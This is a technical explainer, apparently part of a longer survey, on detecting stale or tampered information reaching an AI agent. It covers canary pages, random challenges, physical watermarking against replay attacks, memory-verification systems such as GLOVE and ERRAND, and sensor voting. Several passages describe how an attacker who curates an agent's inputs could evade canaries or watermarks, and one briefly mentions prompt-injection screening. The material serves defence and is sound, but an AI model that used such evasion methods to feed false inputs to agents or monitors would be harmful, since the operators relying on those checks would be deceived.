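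The canary needs a permanent web address, like the pages it is meant to check. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all treat an address with an extra random tag as a different page and download it afresh. A canary whose address changed each time would therefore always look current, even when the agent was reading last night's copy of the supplier's price page at its usual address.

The same three services also reuse pages fetched for one customer to answer another's questions. When the café agent first asks about a supplier's page, the copy it gets may already be hours old because somebody else asked that morning. Nobody else asks about the café's planted page, so the first reading is always fresh. The operator should ignore that reading and use later ones.

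Services may also handle new sites differently from established ones. According to Google's documentation, its tool uses a stored copy of a page that is in Google's index and fetches other pages live. In a small check with an older Gemini model, Google's service downloaded the researchers' new page for every question. A new canary page might therefore never go through the index that holds the supplier's page.

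A canary page's format and length also affect which failures it can detect. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of each page, and none of the three services that could be tested this way read text added by JavaScript. A short, plain canary page would therefore pass even if the model never received the supplier's prices, which a script loads into the page. Chen and colleagues placed codes at five depths in their longer pages to find such gaps, and an operator could do the same.

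### Fresh random challenges

A model may be able to guess the value of a predictable canary. One of the eight counters was a timestamp in a feed of recent earthquakes. Google's fetch failed in every round, but the model still returned timestamps that had never appeared in the feed, with the right time of day and the wrong year. The café's dummy price has the same weakness, since a model that knew the date and had noticed the pattern could answer "160" without opening the table.

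In a random challenge, the operator generates a new code, writes it to the source, and has the agent read it back through its usual tool. The test codes in the search study end in 12 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 280 trillion attempts. Earlier recordings can't contain the code because it didn't exist when they were made. If the agent returns a code that the operator created at 14:05, the copy it read dates from 14:05 or later.

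That guarantee covers only the item that carries the code. The supplier's price-comparison service could return every challenge immediately and still show the rival's old price. To protect the price itself, the café agent would have to send a random number to the rival's server, which would return that number and its current price under one digital signature. The agent would then check the number and the signature. Like an expiry date, this lets the agent reject an old price, but it doesn't depend on the agent's clock. However, the rival has to answer every request, and it could still sign a price it won't honour.

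### Secret noise in the agent's own actions

In 2010, the malware Stuxnet attacked uranium enrichment facilities in Iran, partly through a replay attack. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) describes this as replacing the true sensor readings with a sequence recorded earlier. Replayed readings from a system in a steady state have exactly the same statistics as real ones, as *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) points out, so a drift test does not detect them.

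Control engineers have a more demanding check, the residual test. Suppose the café agent also runs a cold room. Every minute it reads the temperature, sets the cooling power, and uses a model of the room to predict the next reading. The residual is the reading minus the prediction. Over the last N readings, the test calculates

g = sum of (residual² / normal variance of the residual)

In normal operation, g averages N, and the test raises an alarm when g rises well above N. This should catch a replay, since the recording doesn't reflect what the agent is doing now.

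*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) explains why an agent usually can't detect replayed temperature readings by checking its residuals, the differences between the readings it receives and the ones it predicted. The agent corrects its temperature estimate with every reading, so it soon follows the recording. At each step, a fixed factor a multiplies the gap between the agent's current estimate and the one it had at that point in the original recording. If a is 0.5, a gap of eight degrees shrinks to less than a hundredth of a degree in ten readings. The residuals then match those from the time of the recording, which were normal. The test works only if the absolute value of a is greater than one, because then the gap grows until it triggers the alarm.

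Physical watermarking makes the present differ from the recording. The agent adds a small random amount to the cooling power each minute and keeps the amounts secret. The real temperature responds to them slightly. Under a replay, the prediction includes the effect of today's random amounts, while the recording contains the effect of the old ones. For a single sensor, the average of g rises from N to

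N × (1 + 2U / V), where U = b²σ² / (1 − a²)

Here σ² is the variance of the secret noise, b is the effect of one unit of cooling power on the next reading, and V is the normal variance of the residual. The factor of 2 appears because today's noise and the old noise are unrelated, so both add to the mismatch.

The noise hidden in the commands also makes the agent a slightly worse controller. Engineers measure control performance with a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort, where lower is better. The noise adds an amount proportional to its variance, σ², to this sum.

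A better detector extracts more information from the same noise. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (Salimi, Dey and Ahlén, 2018) runs a CUSUM test on each residual together with the secret amount of cooling the agent has just added. The two are unrelated if the readings are real. If the readings are replayed, added cooling lowers the predicted temperature but doesn't change the reading, so the reading is warmer than predicted whenever the agent has added cooling. The residual test misses this pattern because it uses only the size of the errors.

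The table applies the paper's formulas to a replay on the paper's one-variable example system. It gives the approximate detection delay when the mean time to false alarm is at least 1,000 readings.

| Extra control cost | Delay using residuals alone | Delay using residuals and the secret noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 readings | 700 readings |
| 10% | 4,700 readings | 350 readings |
| 20% | 1,200 readings | 170 readings |

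All the delays in the middle column are longer than 1,000 readings, so alarms from the residuals alone would mostly be due to chance. With the secret noise, an agent that reads the temperature every minute and accepts a 10% higher control cost would detect the replay in about six hours, and food could spoil in that time. An operator who wants a faster alarm has to accept rougher control or more false alarms.

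The operator can start without an exact model of the room, because a method by Liu and colleagues learns the system's behaviour while it runs and adjusts the noise to match. In a simulation with a 10% cost budget, they let the method learn for 10,000 readings, then recorded the next 100 and replayed them. The detection score was clearly higher during the replay.

Reading the sensor as often as possible can weaken the method. In the model Yaghooti and colleagues use, shorter intervals make each reading noisier and the watermark signal weaker. For a simulated hovering drone, detection was best with a reading every 0.1 seconds, but the control cost was 38% higher than with a reading every 0.01 seconds.

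Watermarking depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. An attacker who can read the agent's commands can calculate the right response and add it to the fake readings. Adding a false offset to the live readings is simpler and, as Weerakkody and colleagues note, leaves the watermark in place. If an attacker subtracts two degrees from every real reading, the reported temperature still responds to each random change in cooling, but the agent lets the room get two degrees too warm.

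All four studies tested the idea on simulated control systems. A purchasing agent could try something similar by randomly ordering 19, 20 or 22 cases of cups instead of always 20, and checking that the stock reports change accordingly. This check would catch a replay of last month's reports but miss an unrecorded loss of half a case a day, because the deliveries would still show up in full. The agent could instead put a random reference number on each order at no cost, but whoever handles the order can copy that number onto any reply.

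### Canaries that test the checker

Besides testing the channel, an operator can use canaries to test the agent's own checks, by planting items known to be bad and seeing whether the checks reject them. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes this for a platform that produces short reports on cryptocurrency markets. Automated checks examine each report before release, and the test system mixes in deliberately bad reports.

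The checks caught the most obviously bad reports in all 163 rounds. A second group of five reports, which were true but outdated, unoriginal or too minor to matter, was harder to catch. At first the checks caught 33% of them, and the rate stayed there for more than 70 rounds. Roy tried having three language models judge the reports, but they caught between zero and two per round and didn't improve. Fixed rules, including lists of outdated stories and market events, then raised the rate to 100% by round 124, and it stayed there for about 40 more rounds.

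The low starting rate agrees with the other evidence that language models often overlook outdated information that contains no other error. The 100% is harder to interpret because the rules encoded the patterns that the checks had been missing, so they may do much worse on an outdated story that nobody has listed. The group also had only five items, and a check that catches 55% of such items would still catch all five about one time in 20. To measure whether a check has improved, the operator needs new canaries that weren't used to design it.

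In some agent systems, "canary" refers to a different test. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that uses "canary probes" to screen incoming text for prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a common test of this kind, a model must repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text, and the text is treated as hostile if the model doesn't. This doesn't test whether the text is current. Last month's price list would pass because it contains no instructions, and a page with a hidden instruction may be up to date. Springdrift handles old information separately, by halving the confidence assigned to a stored fact every 30 days by default.

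### How many canaries are enough

If a whole feed freezes, one canary in it is enough. Partial failures need more. Suppose a fault freezes a share f of all items at random, and the operator has n canaries that are as likely to freeze as anything else. The chance that at least one of them freezes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of items are frozen, 20 canaries have a 64% chance of detecting the fault, and 60 canaries have a 95% chance. If only 1% are frozen, the operator needs about 300 canaries to reach 95%.

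The canaries have to be spread out. If the items sit on 20 servers and one server freezes, 20 canaries on a single server have only a 5% chance of catching it, while one canary on each server would be certain to catch it. Rereading the same canaries doesn't help if the same items stay frozen, but moving 20 canaries to new random positions every day gives another 64% chance of detection each day. Detection then takes about a day and a half on average, with a 95% chance of detection within three days.

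The formula also requires the check to catch every frozen canary. If the check recognises an outdated item only a third of the time, as in the early rounds of the Kitchen Loop, 60 canaries give the same 64% chance of success as 20 with a perfect check. Comparing a code with a list of known codes avoids these misses.

More canaries also mean more false alarms. A page may be down briefly, or a model may copy a number wrongly. If 1% of readings fail in these ways, 60 canaries produce at least one wrong reading in 45% of rounds. Reading a failed canary a second time before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to 0.6% of rounds, as long as the two errors are independent. The operator also has to allow for the channel's normal delay, since a counter that is 10 hours behind is a cause for alarm in a service that is usually current but not in one that usually runs 11 hours behind.

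These probabilities apply to faults that occur at random. An attacker who curates the agent's inputs can keep the canaries up to date and freeze everything else. If the attacker recognises 40 of 60 canaries, the other 20 still give a 64% chance of catching a freeze that affects a random 5% of inputs. If the attacker recognises all 60, the chance is zero, and adding more canaries of the same kind won't raise it. A canary may be easy to recognise if it is a well-known public counter, a page on the café's own website, or a product that the agent looks up every 45 minutes and never buys.

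An attacker may not need to recognise any canaries. The supplier's comparison service gains most from hiding one number, the rival's new price for cups. If it freezes only that price, every canary will still give its correct reading.

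## Testing stored beliefs against the environment

A canary shows whether a channel works, but an agent can also test a belief directly. Most beliefs an agent relies on imply something about what will happen when it acts. If the café agent's note about free delivery is right, an order for 20 cases of cups will cost 800 dollars. A bill for 860 dollars is a prediction error and casts doubt on the note. The agent could also look up the supplier's terms before ordering. But each re-check takes an action the agent could have spent on its work, so an agent with hundreds of stored beliefs has to choose which to test.

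### From a surprise to a corrected memory

GLOVE, Yin and Du's memory-checking system, treats every stored record as a hypothesis about how the environment behaves now. Suppose the accounts department starts sending the café agent a copy of each invoice. The agent's memory holds ten earlier orders for 20 cases that cost 800 dollars each. When the supplier raises its free-delivery threshold to 50 cases, GLOVE goes through five steps.

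1. After each order, it looks for stored cases in which the agent took the same action in an equivalent situation. It finds the ten earlier orders. If it found none, the memory would have made no prediction, and the result would count as new experience.
2. It calculates the share of those cases that had the outcome the agent has just seen. If the share is below a set threshold, such as 5%, the outcome is surprising. None of the ten orders cost 860 dollars, so the new invoice is.
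3. It counts consecutive surprises for this action in this situation, and an expected outcome resets the count to zero. With a limit of two, the agent pays the delivery charge twice, 120 dollars in all, before GLOVE intervenes.
4. The agent repeats the action in the same situation a set number of times and records what happens.
5. GLOVE deletes the matching old cases and stores the fresh outcomes in their place.

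The first step depends on what counts as an equivalent situation. In a simulated online shop, Yin and Du varied how much product detail two pages had to share to count as equivalent. When no detail had to match, GLOVE compared unlike pages, verification took 38.8 steps per episode, and the average reward was 0.41. When part of the detail had to match, verification took 1.5 steps and the reward rose to 0.68. Requiring all of it to match made almost no further difference.

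The second step can raise false alarms when the agent has few past cases. With n independent cases, the observed share of any one outcome lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of its true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.43 for ten cases and 0.10 for 200. If the supplier had always charged for delivery on one order in five, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no charge in ten orders, and the first charge after that would look like a change. Waiting for repeated surprises before raising an alarm reduces false alarms.

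### How many fresh trials are enough

If an action always has the same outcome, a single trial reveals it. If the outcome varies, the agent has to estimate how likely each possibility is. Yin and Du give a number of trials α that is enough to do this with K possible outcomes:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

With at least this many trials, the estimate's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. For example, if the true probabilities are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the agent estimates 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

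Suppose an order can arrive in full, in part, late or not at all. For an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, the formula gives

α ≥ 2(4 × 0.693 + 2.996) / 0.04 = 288.4

so the agent needs 289 trials. At 800 dollars an order, that would be 231,200 dollars' worth of cups. Halving the permitted error would raise the number to 1,154.

An agent needs far fewer trials to detect that a record is wrong than to estimate all the new probabilities. If the old cases suggest that a delivery charge applies to at most 5% of orders, the chance of three charges in a row is at most 1 in 8,000. GLOVE therefore starts with a few trials and adds more only if the inconsistency persists. Many of a purchasing agent's beliefs concern fixed rules, such as a delivery threshold, and one trial is enough to test these because the result is the same every time.

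### Results before and after a change

Yin and Du let agents build memories in an environment, then changed it twice without notice. In the shop, clicking "Buy Now" opened a page with several buttons, and each change altered which button completed the purchase. In FrozenLake, a grid the agent must cross without stepping into a hole, the holes moved. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the engine became weaker. The table gives the percentage of 20 rounds that GPT-4o completed.

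| Task and memory | Before | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary memory | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop, with GLOVE | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| FrozenLake, ordinary memory | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| FrozenLake, with GLOVE | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| MountainCar, ordinary memory | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| MountainCar, with GLOVE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The old memories ruined performance in the shop and on the grid, and GLOVE restored almost all of it. Two simpler remedies did much worse in the shop. An agent whose memory gradually gave less weight to old entries completed 20% of rounds after each change. An agent that saw a complete record of an earlier successful purchase at every step completed 95% before the changes and none afterwards. Each of these percentages comes from only 20 rounds, so a single round shifts it by five points. Yin and Du also ran the grid task ten times with Qwen3-30B.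 After the second change, the agent with ordinary memory failed every round, and the agent with GLOVE completed 75% in each of the ten runs.

Other changes altered only the score and left the pages the same. A shopper asked for something in a "warm color", and the right answer switched from yellow to red. GPT-4o's score fell from 100 to 75 with ordinary memory, but only from 97.5 to 93.8 with GLOVE, because GLOVE also compares the rewards that follow an action. GLOVE didn't help every agent. One of the four memory designs scored 75 after the change with or without it, and some small models couldn't make good use of the corrected memories. In one shopping test, Qwen2.5-7B completed 15% of rounds with GLOVE and 30% without.

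GLOVE also required many more actions once the environment had changed. Before the shop changed, one agent took 118 actions with GLOVE and 116 without it. After the second change, it took 419 with GLOVE, including 151 verification trials, and 136 without it.

### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

An agent can correct a belief from experience only if it keeps acting in ways that test it. After the first change to the grid, moving down from a certain square led into a hole. After the second change, the move was safe again and the agent needed it to reach the goal. Yin and Du tried a simple memory that always replaced an old outcome with the latest one. With this memory, the agent completed 16 of 20 rounds after the first change but none after the second. In 381 moves it never tried to go down, so it never discovered that the hole was gone.

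The café agent could make the same mistake with a supplier that ran out of cups in March. If it stops ordering there, no delivery can contradict its note that the supplier is unreliable, even after the supplier has restocked.

In this test, GLOVE completed 15 of 20 rounds after the second change. When Yin and Du gave every method 310 actions after the changes, GLOVE completed 31 rounds, although it used 30 of its actions for verification. The best alternative, which erased its whole memory every 30 steps, completed 18. Yin and Du attribute GLOVE's results to its testing of suspect records, even when the agent avoids the action in question. The five steps above don't include such tests, because they flag a belief only after the agent acts and gets an unexpected result. An agent needs some other reason to test a belief it has stopped using, such as an estimate of how useful the answer would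 be.

### Looking before acting

Sometimes an agent can test a belief just by looking. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, gave agents a map of an eight-by-eight FrozenLake grid with a note on whether each square was safe. They then changed about nine squares, mostly in clusters, and asked the agents to cross. At every step, the prompt also contained the current state of the whole grid, including every hole.

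With the outdated map in its prompt, GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of attempts. Its fatal runs lasted 8.5 moves on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it walked into holes that the map marked as safe. Sun and Zhang then added a filter, in which a model compared the notes with the current grid, ten at a time, and deleted any that conflicted with it before the agent set off. The death rate fell to 31.6%. When the model checked all 64 notes at once, the rate fell only to 66.0%.

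The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a hole, out of 250 for each figure.

| Model | Outdated map | Filtered map | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Filtering made the map less dangerous for every model, but having no map was safer still. The map contained nothing useful that the agents couldn't already see, so this test shows the harm from a stale memory but not the benefit a good one normally brings. An agent that can see the current value with no extra step, as on a checkout page, may do better without the old value in its prompt.

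Better detection wouldn't have prevented the remaining deaths. When Sun and Zhang replaced the model's judgments with perfect ones, its success rate changed by no more than two points. GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole even after the filter had removed the misleading note.

The filter also depends on the model's ability to read the current state. GLM-5.1 caught most of the outdated notes when the grid was text but missed nearly all of them when it was an image. It often described the image as matching the note when the two differed, and it reported complete confidence every time.

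### Tools that check their own preconditions

Some agents store whole procedures, such as a short program that fills a shopping cart on a supplier's website. A procedure can go stale when the website changes, so engineers attach tests to it. The tests check a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards.

*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's successful actions on a website into reusable tools with both kinds of condition. If a check fails while a tool is running, the system marks the tool as invalid and replans the task without it. The system also turns each task into a program that needs few calls to a language model. Across 37 tasks in five web applications, the full system was about ten times as fast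 as a standard browser agent, while the stored tools alone made that agent only 1.5 times as fast. The evaluation measured speed and accuracy, so it doesn't show how many website changes the checks would catch.

Like the safety conditions on database writes, these checks catch only what somebody wrote into them. Winston and colleagues use broad conditions, such as whether the browser reached the orders page, so that small variations don't cause false alarms. The café agent's order would pass that check with or without a delivery charge.

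*PreAct* (2026), which describes a similar system, shows why the final result needs its own check. One stored program filled in a contact form and tapped "Save". Every step completed, but the app saved no contact because one field was stale. PreAct therefore reruns each new program from a clean start and stores it only if the program reports success and a separate test confirms the result.

Agents also follow written instructions, which often depend on unstated conditions. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), extracts the assumptions about the environment behind a set of instructions and checks them against known or live conditions. It tries to separate assumptions the procedure needs from incidental details. If the café's ordering instructions call for the bulk order form, "redesigned in March", the form has to exist, but the redesign date doesn't matter.

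### What a re-check is worth

Precondition checks run whenever the agent uses a tool. For other beliefs, the agent has to decide whether a check is worth using an action on. ERRAND, Wu and colleagues' system for maintaining an agent's briefing, bases this decision on the chance that a belief is stale and the value of finding out.

Suppose a fact leaves its recorded value at a rate of λ times a day and, once it has changed, returns at a rate of μ times a day. Let q be the chance that the record is wrong now. Correct records go wrong at rate λ, and wrong records become right again at rate μ, so

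dq/dt = λ(1 − q) − μq

The two effects balance when q reaches q∞ = λ / (λ + μ). Until then, the gap between q and q∞ shrinks exponentially, which gives the belief after a further Δ days without any evidence:

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) × e^(−(λ + μ)Δ)

If changes are permanent, μ is zero and q climbs towards 100%, as in the formula for expiry periods. If changes can reverse, q levels off below 100%. In the fastest-changing group of facts in Wu and colleagues' main experiment, λ was 0.006 and μ was 0.020 per step. A hundred steps after a successful check, q would be 21%, and it would never rise above 23% through age alone. When an item depends on several facts, ERRAND assumes that they change independently and calculates the chance that at least one is wrong.

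The value of checking a record is the difference between how well the agent's best choice does with the check and without it. Let g be what the agent gains by relying on a correct record instead of ignoring it, and let ℓ be what it loses by relying on a wrong one.

- If the agent relies on the record without checking, it can expect (1 − q)g − qℓ.
- If it does without the record, it gets zero.
- If it checks first, it relies on the record only when the record is right, and can expect (1 − q)g.

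The value of checking is the third amount minus the larger of the first two, which simplifies to

value = min(q × ℓ, (1 − q) × g)

A check is worthless if it can't change what the agent does. If q, the probability that the record is wrong, is near 0, the agent would rely on the record even without a check, and if q is near 1, it would avoid it. A check is most valuable when relying on the record and avoiding it look equally good, at q = g / (g + ℓ).

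For example, the café agent is about to order 20 cases of cups. Its usual supplier charges 800 dollars if delivery is still free and 860 if it isn't. A rival charges 840 dollars including delivery. If the note about free delivery is right, relying on it saves 40 dollars compared with buying from the rival, so g is 40. If the note is wrong, relying on it costs 20 dollars more than buying from the rival, so ℓ is 20.

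| Chance that the note is wrong | Best choice without a check | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | usual supplier | $0.60 |
| 23% | usual supplier | $4.60 |
| 67% | either | $13.33 |
| 90% | rival | $4.00 |
| 99% | rival | $0.40 |

Suppose that looking up the terms takes one action, and the agent's other work is worth 1 dollar per action. If its note is 30 days old and there is a 3% chance that the terms have changed, the agent should order without checking. If an email about "updated terms" raises the chance to 23%, it should check first. At 99%, it should buy from the rival without checking. For a single order, checking is worthwhile only if the chance is between 5% and 97.5%.

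A check is worth more when its answer applies to several orders. If the café will place ten orders while the answer remains useful, the check is worth ten times as much, or 6 dollars at a 3% chance, and the agent should make it. ERRAND multiplies the value of a check by how often the agent uses the item and how long the answer is likely to matter, and reduces it for items far from the agent's current position. It then divides the result by the number of actions the check needs and compares that figure with a threshold. The threshold rises when the agent has used up its allowance for checks and falls when it has some to spare.

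### Spending a limited number of checks

ERRAND first collects any evidence that requires no extra work. If the café agent buys napkins from its cup supplier, the checkout page will show whether delivery is still free, and the agent can update its note about cups. When a belief becomes too doubtful to use, ERRAND hides it from the agent but keeps comparing it with what the agent observes. It also keeps old values, so if a supplier goes back to its previous terms, the agent can restore them without learning them again.

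Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in the same simulated world where, without re-checks, success was 85.8% on items that were still true and 6.3% on items that had changed. The agent, a Qwen3-8B model, started with 26 true items of information and spent 2,000 steps visiting sites and delivering goods. The results exclude the first 300 steps.

They then compared several ways of using up to 12 of every 100 actions for re-checks. "Eager" re-checking tests the most doubtful item whenever the allowance permits. The last row shows an ideal case in which the agent knows exactly which items are stale without re-checking, and ignores them.

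| Method | Steps spent on checks | Success on all relevant steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Fixed schedule | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Eager re-checking | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| Perfect knowledge of which items are stale | 0% | 53.8% |

Random, scheduled and eager checks were about equally good, so checking the most doubtful item first helped little by itself. ERRAND gained another 10.0 points. With no limit on checks, it still checked on 11.0% of steps, while eager re-checking did so on 70.7% and succeeded on only 67.4% of the relevant steps. Knowing exactly what was stale helped little without re-checks, because the agent could discard an old value but didn't learn the new one.

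To illustrate the difference, Wu and colleagues chose a pair of runs and traced one item through both. The eager agent confirmed the item's value at step 503, but the value changed at step 641, and the agent failed when it used the old one at step 720. ERRAND had not checked the item at all, but it saw the new value at step 690 while checking another item at the same site, and it succeeded at step 722.

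The 10-point gain includes steps where better maintenance kept the agent from using a stale item. On steps where the agent used an item, ERRAND was only 1.8 points ahead of eager re-checking, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gain also shrank to 2.1 points with a model half the size. Good estimates of the probability that an item was stale mattered more than any other part of the method. When Wu and colleagues made ERRAND treat confirming and contradicting evidence alike, success fell by 13.0 points.

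### The same problem in web crawling

A search engine has a similar problem, because it can't revisit every page all the time. Wu and colleagues trace their approach partly to the work of Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina, who published methods for scheduling a web crawler's visits in 2000 and 2003. The standard model assumes, like the expiry formula, that a page changes at random, on average λ times a day. If the crawler returns every τ days, the copy is current for this share of the time:

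(1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

Checking the fastest-changing pages most often can be a poor use of an agent's checks. Suppose one price changes ten times a day, another changes once a day, and the agent can make two checks a day. Checking each price once keeps the agent's stored prices current 37% of the time on average. Dividing the checks in proportion to how often the prices change lowers this to 18%, and using both on the faster price lowers it to 10%. Using both on the slower price gives the best result of the four, 39%. The faster price goes out of date so quickly that regular checks accomplish little. If the agent needs that price, it should look it up immediately before each purchase.

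A crawler's only job is to keep its copies current, but an agent has tasks to complete, and fresher beliefs are useful only if they help with those tasks. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the agent that knew exactly which items were stale used outdated items only 3.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for ERRAND, but it completed far fewer of its tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

ERRAND's formulas need the rates at which facts change, and the main experiment supplied them. In a harder test in a second simulated world, Wu and colleagues varied the true rate tenfold without giving it to ERRAND. Its success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%, at most 2.9 points below a version that was given the rate. A fixed schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last did nearly as well at the slowest rate but fell to 46.7% at the fastest. An agent can therefore work with a rough estimate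 of the rate if it updates that estimate from what it observes.

Real records may contain too little history to provide even that. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a public registry of tools for AI agents for 89 days. Tool servers that had changed their descriptions before were almost five times as likely to change them in the next period as servers that had not (13.8% against 2.8%). But only 5% of servers had ever changed theirs. Among 1,000 servers, about seven of the 50 that had changed before would change again, along with about 27 of the other 950. Re-checking only the 50 would therefore find about a fifth of these changes. It would also miss changes at newly added servers, which made up roughly half of the total.

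Re-checks also depend on accurate answers, which the environment gave in all of these experiments. Re-checking a price through a tool whose table is no longer updated does harm, because the result appears to confirm the old price. The agent then resets its estimated chance of staleness to nearly zero and postpones the next check. A supplier that controls the answer can deliberately cause the same error.

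GLOVE's fresh trials require actions that are safe to repeat. Repeating a move on a simulated grid does little harm, but repeating an order buys more cups. PreAct has the same problem because it performs a task's actions a second time before storing a program, and a real supplier can't be reset to a clean start. For such cases, GLOVE has a slower mode that hides the doubtful record and waits for ordinary work to provide new evidence. On the grid, an agent in this mode recovered from two changes at episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions freely.

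The agent can often find a harmless substitute, such as reading the supplier's terms, asking for a quote, or filling a shopping cart and checking the total without paying. But a substitute may not match the real outcome exactly. For example, a quote could leave out a charge that appears only on the invoice.

Separate checks matter most for beliefs the agent rarely uses, because ordinary work keeps frequently used ones up to date. ERRAND beat eager re-checking by 2.3 points on steps where the briefing covered every fact the agent needed, and by 12.9 points where the briefing's coverage was thinnest. But ERRAND multiplies the value of a check by how often the agent uses the belief. In one test, Wu and colleagues removed the orders that required the agent to fetch things. The agent then never used its beliefs about fetching at distant sites, so ERRAND put the value of checking them at zero.

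An agent that estimates future use from its own records won't check a belief it has never used. That is reasonable if it will never need the belief, but not if it will need it in an emergency. Suppose the café agent has a note saying which company repairs the cold room at night. The room breaks down about once in three years, there is a 10% chance that the note is out of date, and relying on an outdated note would spoil 2,000 dollars' worth of food. The expected loss over the next year is 0.1 × 2,000 / 3, or about 67 dollars, which easily justifies a phone call. If the agent has never used the note, it will estimate the loss as zero and won't call. The operator has to make the agent assume a minimum rate of use for such beliefs, or schedule their checks separately.

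## Independent sensing and when it is really independent

If the price tool's table has stopped updating, a second call to the tool returns the same old price. Independent sensing avoids this by observing the same fact through a channel that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The café agent could phone the supplier about a price, or check its stock ledger against the storeroom camera. A second channel is less useful the more causes of failure it shares with the first, and the two often share more than the operator realises.

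### Comparing two readings

The agent first has to adjust the readings to the same time. Suppose the ledger shows 90 cases of cups at 6 p.m. and the camera estimates 78 at 10 p.m. Between those times, a van took four cases to the cafés, so the ledger's figure for 10 p.m. is 86, and the gap is 8 cases instead of 12.

Next, the agent compares the gap with its expected noise. If the two readings have unrelated errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standardised gap is

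z = (reading 1 − reading 2) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With a standard deviation of 4 cases for the camera and 3 for the ledger, the denominator of z is 5. A gap of 8 cases gives z = 1.6, and noise alone would produce a gap at least that large on 11% of evenings. Without the alignment, z would be 2.4. Noise alone would produce a gap at least that large on fewer than 2% of evenings, so the agent might have raised an alarm about cups that were on the van.

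If the gap is too large to be noise, the agent has to decide which source to trust, and past error rates can help. Suppose the price tool is out of date 10% of the time, the supplier's phone line is wrong 1% of the time, and the two fail independently. If they disagree because exactly one is wrong, the odds that the tool is the wrong one are 0.10 × 0.99 to 0.01 × 0.90, or 11 to 1.

An error that both sources share cancels out when the agent subtracts one reading from the other. If the supplier starts packing fewer cups in each case, the camera and the ledger still show the same number of cases, and both overstate the number of cups. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that score items. Comparing their scores can reveal how their biases differ, but not a bias they share.

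### Outvoting bad sources

A third source can settle a disagreement if only one of the three is wrong. In general, if up to f sources may be bad, the good ones outnumber them only when there are at least 2f + 1 in total, so outvoting two bad sources takes five. Noticing a problem takes only f + 1 sources, because at least one of them is good and will contradict a wrong value from the others.

Numerical readings rarely match exactly, so the agent can use their median. If at most f of 2f + 1 readings are bad, the f + 1 readings at or above the median include a good one, and so do the f + 1 at or below it. The median therefore lies within the range of the good readings, however extreme the bad ones are.

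Majority voting is worse at correcting stale data than random errors. Two sources with random errors seldom give the same wrong number, but stale copies of a price usually all show the old one. If three of five sources still list a rival's cups at 42 dollars and two list the new price of 36, a majority vote picks the old price.

Operators of computers that set their clocks over the internet face the same choice. *Network Time Protocol BCP* (Reilly, 2019), the official guidance, has a section on using enough time sources. An early draft pointed out that an operator with three sources has only two left if one becomes unreachable, which is a reason to use four.

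### Estimating a state from partly corrupted sensors

Voting requires sources that measure the same thing. For sensors that measure different parts of a system, control engineers have a matching result, known as secure state estimation. The system's state x is a list of numbers that changes by a known rule, and each of p sensors measures some combination of them:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

yᵢ(t) = Cᵢ x(t) + eᵢ(t)

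The error eᵢ is zero for a sound sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. At most k sensors are corrupted, and nobody knows which. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state, and k-sparse observable if it stays observable after any k sensors are removed. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the exact state can be recovered from noiseless sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

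The factor of two arises because two states might each fit the readings if a different set of up to k sensors were wrong. At least p − 2k sensors are correct in both cases, so both states must predict the same readings for them. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

For example, suppose a storeroom holds 100 cases of cups and 60 of lids, and a case of lids weighs twice as much as a case of cups. Four sensors should report 100 cases of cups, 60 cases of lids, 160 cases in total, and a weight equal to 220 cases of cups, but the cup sensor is stuck at 130. The agent assumes that one sensor is wrong. If it ignores the cup sensor, the other three readings are consistent. If it ignores the lid sensor instead, it infers 130 cases of cups and 30 of lids, which would weigh as much as 190 cases of cups, not 220. Ignoring either of the other two sensors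 also leads to a contradiction.

Without the scale, the agent could see that 130 and 60 don't add up to 160, but any of the three remaining sensors could be at fault. The three-sensor system is only 1-sparse observable, which is enough to detect one bad sensor but not to identify it.

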